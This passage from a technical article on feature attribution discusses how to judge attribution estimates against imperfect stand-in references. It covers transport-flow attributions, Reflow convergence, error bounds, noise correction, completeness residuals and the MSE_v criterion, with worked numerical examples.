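The field mismatch and the RAE against the reference have a correlation of 1, yet every step of training moves the attribution further from the oracle. Checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem either, because each attribution sums to 3. Early checkpoints are usually worse in every respect, so real training may well not behave like this, but if it did, the checkpoint test would give the same result.

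The test does support a more modest claim, that a real classifier's attributions change gradually as the flow changes, without sudden jumps that would make the stability theorem irrelevant in practice. The theorem's proof works for any two fields that are smooth enough, including an early checkpoint and a late one, so neither has to be optimal. If the reference field were known to be close to the ideal one, this gradual change would be a good reason to trust its attribution, but the experiment doesn't test whether it is close.

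The paper's flow consistency error, which compares a path's velocity with the learned field, also favors the transport method by construction. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.005 for the transport method and about 10,000 for Integrated Gradients. The transport method generates its paths from the learned field, so its error has to be near zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the measure as an internal diagnostic, not as a way to rank methods.

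The deletion test doesn't depend on the flow, but it has the weaknesses of all such tests. With zeros as the replacement value, the transport method scored 0.456 on CIFAR-10, against 0.670 for Integrated Gradients and 0.444 for DDIM, a path taken from a diffusion model (another kind of image generator). On CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, the scores were 0.184, 0.188 and 0.175, in the same order. The standard deviations were around 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CelebA-HQ. The transport method is competitive, as stated in the paper, but we can't tell from scores this close whether its path is near the optimal one.

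### Where a converged flow can end up

Reflow is not certain to reach the optimal flow in the end, which makes the case for the reference checkpoint much weaker. Reflow stops changing the flow once its loss is zero, meaning that all the paths are straight and no two of them are at the same point at the same time. The optimal flow has this property, but so do others.

*Limit Points of Reflow with Minibatch Optimal Transport* (Chambolle and Hertrich, 2026) describes a family of examples in which both distributions are the same two-dimensional standard normal. The optimal flow leaves every point where it is. Another flow moves each point in a straight line to where a 60° rotation about the centre would put it, so each point travels a distance equal to its starting distance from the centre. This flow also produces the correct distribution, because rotating a standard normal about its centre doesn't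 change it. The paths are straight and the points never collide, so the Reflow loss is zero and further rounds leave the flow unchanged, even though it isn't optimal.

The choice of flow can change the attribution completely. If a model adds its two features and the input is (1, 0), the optimal flow gives the baseline (1, 0), which equals the input, so the attribution is (0, 0). The turning flow gives the baseline (0.5, −0.87) and the attribution (0.5, 0.87). Yet a checkpoint of the turning flow would appear fully converged on any test of straightness or loss.

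Training that starts from random pairs would not arrive at this particular flow, since for Gaussians the first round already finds the optimal pairing. There is no such theorem for photographs. One proposed fix is to allow only velocity fields that are the gradient of some function, as the optimal field always is. Zhang and colleagues' training objective does not include this restriction, and the restriction would not be enough to guarantee an optimal flow. Hertrich and colleagues construct a case in which the distribution splits into separate pieces at intermediate times. The flow is optimal within each piece but sends some pieces to the wrong destinations, and even the restricted version of Reflow leaves it unchanged. They note that real datasets are often in separate pieces.

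The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) concludes that the reliability of rectified flows as solvers of optimal transport "remains limited". Chambolle and Hertrich observe that the known guarantees need strong regularity assumptions that often fail and that nobody can check during training. They weaken these assumptions by combining the gradient restriction with a step that optimally re-pairs small batches of points in every round, but they still need conditions on the shape of the distributions.

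Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, calling the learned flow a tractable approximation with no guarantee of optimality. They also warn that a flow trained on data with poor coverage or spurious correlations may add its own biases to the explanation.

### How much separately trained flows differ

A reference checkpoint also comes from a single training run, and another run would have produced a different reference. Zhang and colleagues trained flows with three random seeds and compared the resulting attribution maps.

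| Flow | SSIM between seeds | Rank correlation between seeds | Variance per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round (1-RF) | 0.716 | 0.662 | 0.0032 |
| After one Reflow (2-RF) | 0.911 | 0.882 | 0.0010 |

One-round flows trained with different seeds disagree substantially, with a rank correlation of 0.66. Hertrich and colleagues note that the training problem has a unique solution, so perfectly trained one-round flows would give identical maps whatever the seed. At least some of these flows are therefore well short of that solution, and this error is separate from the gap between that solution and the optimal flow. Using one of them as the reference would mean scoring other attributions partly against the random effects of a single training run.

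Reflow makes the attributions from different seeds much more similar. This is useful in practice, because an explanation that changes with the seed of an auxiliary network is hard to defend. Zhang and colleagues link the improvement to lower kinetic action, which fell from 3,179 to 3,007. This 5% drop is smaller than the standard deviations of about 300 that they report for each figure, so lower action may not be the main reason. Straighter paths or more consistent training pairs could also explain the improvement.

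The comparison uses rescaled maps, so its figures can't be converted into an RAE or used to check whether the seeds agree on the size of the attributions. Agreement between seeds also doesn't show that the flows are close to the oracle. In the two-feature example, every perfectly trained one-round flow would give (2.43, 0.57), so the correlation between seeds would be 1, but each flow would still have an RAE of 0.27.

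## Deciding whether a stand-in reference is good enough

A stand-in reference r does not have to equal the oracle o. Its own error only has to be small compared with the differences a study wants to measure. The reference error expresses this as a fraction:

δ = ‖r − o‖₂ / ‖r‖₂

Let R be the estimate's RAE against the stand-in, leaving out ε. The estimate lies a distance R‖r‖ from r, and the oracle lies a distance δ‖r‖ from r. By the triangle inequality, the estimate is between |R − δ|‖r‖ and (R + δ)‖r‖ away from the oracle. The norm of the oracle is between (1 − δ)‖r‖ and (1 + δ)‖r‖. If δ is below 1, it follows that

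|R − δ| / (1 + δ) ≤ RAE against the oracle ≤ (R + δ) / (1 − δ)

For R = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the RAE against the oracle is between 0.048 and 0.158, and both extremes can occur. In the credit example, suppose the stand-in is r = (4, −2, 2, 1) and an estimate is 10% larger than r for every feature. The RAE against the oracle is then 0.158 if the oracle is 5% smaller than r for every feature, and 0.048 if it is 5% larger.

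With this stand-in, a researcher needs an R below 0.045 to be sure that the true RAE is below 0.10, because even an estimate that matches the stand-in perfectly could be 5.3% away from the oracle.

### Ranking two estimates

Suppose two estimates have RAEs of R₁ and R₂ against the stand-in, and R₁ is smaller. The first is at most (R₁ + δ)‖r‖ from the oracle, and the second is at least (R₂ − δ)‖r‖ from it. If we know only R₁, R₂ and δ, we can be certain that the first estimate is closer to the oracle only if R₂ − R₁ is more than 2δ. Estimates F and A have RAEs of 0.170 and 0.200, so F is certain to be closer if δ is below 0.015.

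The vectors themselves give a slightly better rule. The order changes only if the oracle lies beyond the plane of points that are equally far from both estimates. The distance from r to that plane is

(‖e₂ − r‖² − ‖e₁ − r‖²) / (2‖e₁ − e₂‖)

For F and A, this is (1 − 0.72)/(2 × 1.4) = 0.1 points, or 2% of the norm of r, so F is certainly better than A if δ is below 0.02. The two rules agree in the worst case, when the estimates lie on exactly opposite sides of the stand-in.

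Neither rule is much use without a value for δ, which is defined in terms of the unknown oracle. How well researchers can estimate δ depends on whether the stand-in's error varies between runs.

### Noise that changes between runs

A Shapley sampler gives slightly different numbers each time. Write its result as r = o + n, where the noise n averages zero and is independent of the estimate. Then the expected squared distance is

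E‖e − r‖² = ‖e − o‖² + E‖n‖²

The last term is the total variance of the noise, which makes every estimate look worse on average, even a perfect one. With R = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the typical RAE against the oracle is about √(0.10² − 0.05²) = 0.087. This is a much tighter estimate than the range of 0.048 to 0.158, which allows for every kind of error.

The noise adds the same expected amount to every estimate's squared error, so it cancels when researchers subtract one method's average squared error from another's. With enough inputs, they can rank two methods reliably even if the gap between them is much smaller than 2δ. The noise still distorts the ratio of the two errors. If the true squared errors are 1 and 4 and the noise adds 3, the measured errors are 4 and 7, so a fourfold advantage looks less than twofold.

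#### Removing the noise with a second reference

A second, independent reference removes the extra term. Let r₁ = o + n₁ and r₂ = o + n₂. Multiplying the two differences entry by entry and adding up the products gives

(e − r₁)·(e − r₂) = ‖e − o‖² − (e − o)·(n₁ + n₂) + n₁·n₂

The last two terms average zero, so the expected value is the squared error against the oracle.

Suppose the oracle in the credit example is (4, −2, 2, 1), and two sampling runs give r₁ = (4.3, −2.3, 2.1, 1.1) and r₂ = (4.2, −1.7, 2.1, 1.2).

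| Estimate | Squared distance to r₁ | Squared distance to r₂ | Product | True squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0 |
| F | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The product also equals the average of the two squared distances minus half the squared distance between the references. So the correction measures the noise by how much the references disagree, then subtracts it.

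For a single input, the product can be far from the true value and even negative, so researchers should average it over many inputs before taking a square root. The estimate also has to be independent of both references. If it comes from the same random samples as r₁, part of the noise cancels and the estimate looks more accurate than it is. GUIDED-AP's measurements had a small advantage of this kind because they shared rounding errors with the original reference.

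#### A stopping rule for samplers

Software can also measure sampling noise within a single run. Jullum and colleagues describe the shapr package, which repeatedly resamples the subsets it has already evaluated and records how much the Shapley values vary. For each input, it divides the largest standard deviation of any feature by the gap between the highest and lowest Shapley values. It stops when the median of this ratio over all inputs falls below a threshold, and they mention 0.01 as a value. In the credit example the gap is 6 points, so the largest standard deviation would have to be below 0.06 points for the ratio to fall below 0.01.

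This is a proper convergence rule, but because it uses a median, almost half of the inputs can miss the threshold. It also measures only the noise from choosing subsets. If the software's model of the absent features is wrong, v(S) is wrong for every subset, and using more subsets only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

### Error that every run repeats

Li and colleagues know the true Shapley values in their simulations, so they can measure the two kinds of error separately. In one experiment, they repeat the estimation 100 times and split the mean squared error into the variance between repetitions and the squared bias, which is the squared distance between the average estimate and the true value. When the true values are unknown, repeating the estimation only lets you measure the variance.

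Bias in the stand-in is especially misleading when the estimate shares it. Suppose the oracle is (4, −2, 2, 1), but a training run converges to (2, −2, 4, 1), which swaps the attributions for income and years in the job. A researcher uses the run's final checkpoint as the stand-in and scores two estimates against it.

| Estimate | RAE against the stand-in | RAE against the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint: (2.1, −2, 3.9, 1) | 0.03 | 0.54 |
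| F: (4, −2, 1.4, 1.6) | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The ranking is reversed. Comparing more checkpoints from the same run would not reveal the problem, because they all contain the same swap. The two-reference correction would not help either, because if both references contain the same bias b, the product measures the squared distance from the estimate to o + b.

Taking the median of several stand-ins helps only if most of them are right. *Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences* (2026) studies a case where researchers cannot observe what users prefer, so they attribute several proxies instead. If more than half of the proxies have uncontaminated attributions for a given feature, the median shows whether that feature matters and in which direction, even when each proxy has its own unknown scale. With unknown scales, the median does not give exact sizes or a valid ranking of the features,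 so it cannot serve as a reference for RAE. The proxies do not have to be independent, but if three of five stand-ins were checkpoints with the same fault, the median would be wrong even if the other two were correct.

### Practical checks

Four checks can help to detect errors in a stand-in:

| Check | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole calculation with another seed | Noise between runs | Bias common to all seeds |
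| Use more integration steps | Error from the finite number of steps | A wrong path or baseline |
| Test the method where the oracle is known | Total error in that case | Problems that arise only in the real case |
| Compare attributions between epochs | Whether training still changes the attribution | Whether the attribution is correct |

A new seed is useful only if it affects everything that could vary. For a trained stand-in, this means new initial weights and a new order of the training data, not further training from a saved checkpoint. Even then, runs can agree on a wrong answer, as all perfectly trained one-round flows do in the two-feature transport example.

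The change in an attribution when the number of steps doubles can give an estimate of the remaining error. With a left Riemann sum, the remaining error is about as large as the change. In the sine example, going from 10 to 20 steps changed the attribution by 0.037 and left an error of 0.039. With the midpoint rule, the remaining error is about a third of the change.

Of these checks, only a small test case measures the distance to an oracle. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) uses one in the related field of data attribution. Finding the exact error for a training example requires retraining the model without it, which takes too much computation for large models. The paper derives a formula that needs less computation and adds up the approximation error over the steps of training. It then compares the formula's results with the true error on two small networks for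 recognising handwritten digits, each trained at two learning rates, and the two follow each other closely. This is good evidence for the formula, but applying it to a large model assumes that no new source of error arises there. A useful test case should contain the difficulties of the real problem, such as strong interactions and correlated features.

#### Attribution drift

*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tracks how attributions change while two small language models learn to classify text. Dhayalkar computes attributions for the same 500 examples after each of five epochs (passes through the training data). The drift between successive epochs is 1 minus the Spearman correlation between their absolute attributions, averaged over the examples. The attributions count as stable from the first epoch at which the average of two successive drift values is no higher than the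 median drift for the run.

In every run, the stabilisation point was epoch 3, and accuracy rose by less than two percentage points afterwards. But the definition gives epoch 3 for any run in which drift falls steadily. Five epochs produce four drift values, for epochs 2 to 5. At epoch 3, the rule compares the average of the values for epochs 3 and 4 with the median of all four, and the two are equal if drift falls steadily. Drift values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would give the same result as 0.4, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, although in the first case the attributions are still changing a great deal.

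Researchers who use drift to check a stand-in should report the drift itself or compare it with a threshold fixed in advance. They should measure it with RAE instead of a rank correlation of absolute values, which would show no drift if every sign reversed. Comparing the last checkpoint with much earlier ones is also worthwhile, since small changes can add up.

A model with low drift can still rely on poor evidence. In a second experiment, Dhayalkar added a label-matching special token to about 80% of the training examples. The token's share of attribution peaked near the stabilisation point, while accuracy on clean text remained high.

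### The completeness residual

The completeness check becomes a measurement if researchers record the size of the mismatch, called the residual:

residual = |Σᵢ eᵢ − (f(x) − f(x′))|

Zhang and colleagues measured it for their transport method on photographs of birds:

| Integration steps | Average residual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.483 | 19.30% |
| 20 | 0.895 | 11.65% |
| 50 | 0.411 | 5.34% |
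| 100 | 0.229 | 2.98% |
| 200 | 0.101 | 1.34% |

Twenty times as many steps reduced the residual by a factor of about 15, which is close to what theory predicts. The paper proves that the residual is at most MV²/(2K), where K is the number of steps, M limits the curvature of the score and V limits the speed along the path. Doubling K halves this bound. At the paper's default of 50 steps, about 5% of the change in the score is still unaccounted for, so a stand-in used to measure errors of a few per cent should use more steps.

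A large residual proves that an attribution is wrong. If the oracle is complete, the residual equals |Σ(eᵢ − oᵢ)|, so the L1 error is at least as large as the residual and the L2 error is at least the residual divided by √d. For example, estimate A has four features and a residual of 1 point, so its L2 error must be at least 0.5. Its actual L2 error is 1.

A small residual proves much less. Estimate B has a residual of zero, but its RAE is 0.566. Zhang and colleagues rightly call completeness "necessary but not sufficient".

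Forcing the residual to zero can make an attribution worse. Subtracting estimate A's extra point from savings gives (4.8, −2.4, 2.4, 0.2), which is complete, but it raises the RAE from 0.20 to 0.25.

The residual also cannot detect a wrong baseline. If the transport method's flow pairs a photograph with the wrong noise image, the residual can still be zero.

### Choosing between stand-ins with MSE_v

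Researchers who want conditional Shapley values often have several possible stand-ins, one for each way of modelling the absent features. The MSE_v criterion compares them without an oracle:

MSE_v = average of (f(x) − v̂(S, x))²

The average runs over inputs x and subsets S, and v̂ is the method's estimate of v. Under the conditional rule, no other prediction of f(x) from the known values has a smaller expected squared error than the true v(S). As Jullum and colleagues explain, this means that

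average of (v − v̂)² = average of (f − v̂)² − average of (f − v)²

The first term on the right is MSE_v. The second is unknown but the same for every method, so a lower MSE_v indicates a better estimate of v.

In the earlier lending model, which scores applicants at 10 × income, the true v for savings alone is 8 × savings. Suppose one method uses 0, the interventional answer, and another uses 6 × savings. Both methods are exact when income is known.

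| Value used for savings alone | MSE_v | Squared error in v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 32 |
| 6 × savings | 20 | 2 |
| 8 × savings (correct) | 18 | 0 |

The first two scores differ by 30, which is exactly how much their errors differ. But the ratio of the scores is 2.5, while the ratio of the errors is 16. Someone who knows only the scores of 50 and 20 can tell which method is better, but not whether the better one is almost perfect.

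MSE_v ranks methods but does not show how far any of them is from the best possible result, which is the first of two drawbacks that Jullum and colleagues mention. It therefore cannot provide δ. The criterion is also suitable only for conditional values, because the interventional method scores poorly on it despite being exact by its own definition.

The second drawback is that MSE_v measures errors in v rather than in the Shapley values, where they can cancel. With two features, the first Shapley value is

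φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

If a method overestimates both v(1) and v(2) by 2 points, the errors cancel and both Shapley values are correct. If it overestimates v(1) by 2 and underestimates v(2) by 2, one Shapley value is 2 points too high and the other 2 points too low. The squared error in v is the same in both cases.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters on simulated data. The eight features came from a known normal distribution, so the true Shapley values could be calculated as precisely as needed. MSE_v was roughly linearly related to the mean absolute error of the Shapley values, and the two metrics gave very similar, though not identical, rankings of the methods. MSE_v is therefore a reasonable way to choose a stand-in, but a slightly lower MSE_v is weak evidence of more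 accurate Shapley values.

On real data, the unknown term can be no larger than the lowest MSE_v that any method achieves. On an abalone dataset, the method that treats features as independent had an MSE_v of 8.67, while a neural network that generates plausible values for absent features had 1.18. The first method's squared error in v is therefore at least about 7.5, the difference between the two scores. On a diabetes dataset, three methods scored 0.127, 0.127 and 0.128, so they may all be nearly exact or all have errors of a similar size.

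### Evidence from related measurements

*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) suggests caution about trusting a stand-in because its model performs well, although the paper does not measure RAE. It traces an AI agent's actions, such as cancelling a flight, back to the earlier steps they depend on. Many agents run on models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, so the attributions are computed with a separate, smaller model.

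An experiment on what makes a good proxy used agents that ran on the open model Qwen3.5-9B. It measured how well each proxy reproduced the agent's actions and how highly it ranked the step that annotators had marked as the source. Two Granite models, with about 2 and 8 billion parameters, reproduced the actions much worse than Qwen3.5-9B did but ranked the sources higher.

Similar behaviour is therefore not a reliable sign of better attributions. The result does not show that Granite's attributions were closer to Qwen3.5-9B's, because the annotations describe the visible record of events, not the model's internal computation. A proxy could be better at finding the step that people consider relevant while relying on different evidence than the agent did. Likewise, low training loss or high accuracy in a reference checkpoint cannot replace checking its attributions directly.

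#### Calibrating against pairs of references

It is also hard to decide how large a distance is normal. Cosma and Finke (2026) face this problem in *RULER*, their paper on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of certain training records from a model without retraining it from scratch. They use cosine similarity to compare the unlearned model's internal representations with those of a reference model retrained without those records.

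The raw similarity is hard to interpret because the value expected after successful unlearning depends on the dataset and the seed. Cosma and Finke therefore subtract the median similarity for records that both models were supposed to keep. If unlearning has worked, the difference should be zero. They tested this on 450 pairs of retrained models, using ten models for each of ten datasets. No unlearning had taken place in these models, and the differences were centred approximately on zero.

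Researchers could calibrate attributions in a similar way by training several references and measuring the distances between them. If the references differ only by independent noise, a perfect estimate is typically closer to each of them than they are to each other. An estimate that is further from the references than they are from each other has an error of its own, or at least a bias they do not share.

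*RULER* also shows how fragile such a calibration can be. The main experiments used the same seed for the original and retrained models and processed all the training data at once. When Cosma and Finke used small batches instead, the result changed sign for three of the four unlearning methods, from about −0.001 to about +0.006. This change in procedure had a larger effect than the one they were trying to detect. In the main experiments, subtracting the mean instead of the median reduced the number of statistically significant results from all 12 to only 3. A calibration should therefore reproduce the training procedure of the real comparison, and researchers should choose its details before they see the results.

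### When the checkpoint is the target

Sometimes a checkpoint's own attribution is the target. Suppose a lender compresses its credit model to run on cheaper hardware and wants to know whether the explanations have stayed the same. The target is then the original model's attribution, because the lender is comparing against that model. If the original gives (4, −2, 2, 1) and the compressed model gives F, the RAE of 0.17 is the size of the change. δ does not apply because the original is not standing in for a better model.

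The same is true when researchers ask how fine-tuning has affected a model's attributions. Dhayalkar's drift measures this effect. Each epoch's attribution explains the model as it was at that epoch, so the change in attributions between two epochs is a fact about those two models, even if training is far from finished.

The baseline and other attribution choices should stay the same, but the totals may differ because the two models can score the applicant differently. If the original model scores the applicant 5 points above the baseline and the compressed model scores them 6 points above it, the compressed model's attributions should add up to 6.

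Numerical noise still matters if either attribution comes from sampling. Researchers can extend the earlier correction by running the sampler twice for each model, with all four runs independent. If the new model's attributions are e₁ and e₂ and the original's are r₁ and r₂, the expected value of (e₁ − r₁)·(e₂ − r₂) is the squared change without the noise.

A large change is also not necessarily a fault. If fine-tuning stopped the model from relying on a token that revealed the label, the attributions should change a lot. The same RAE would be concerning after compression, which aims to preserve the model.
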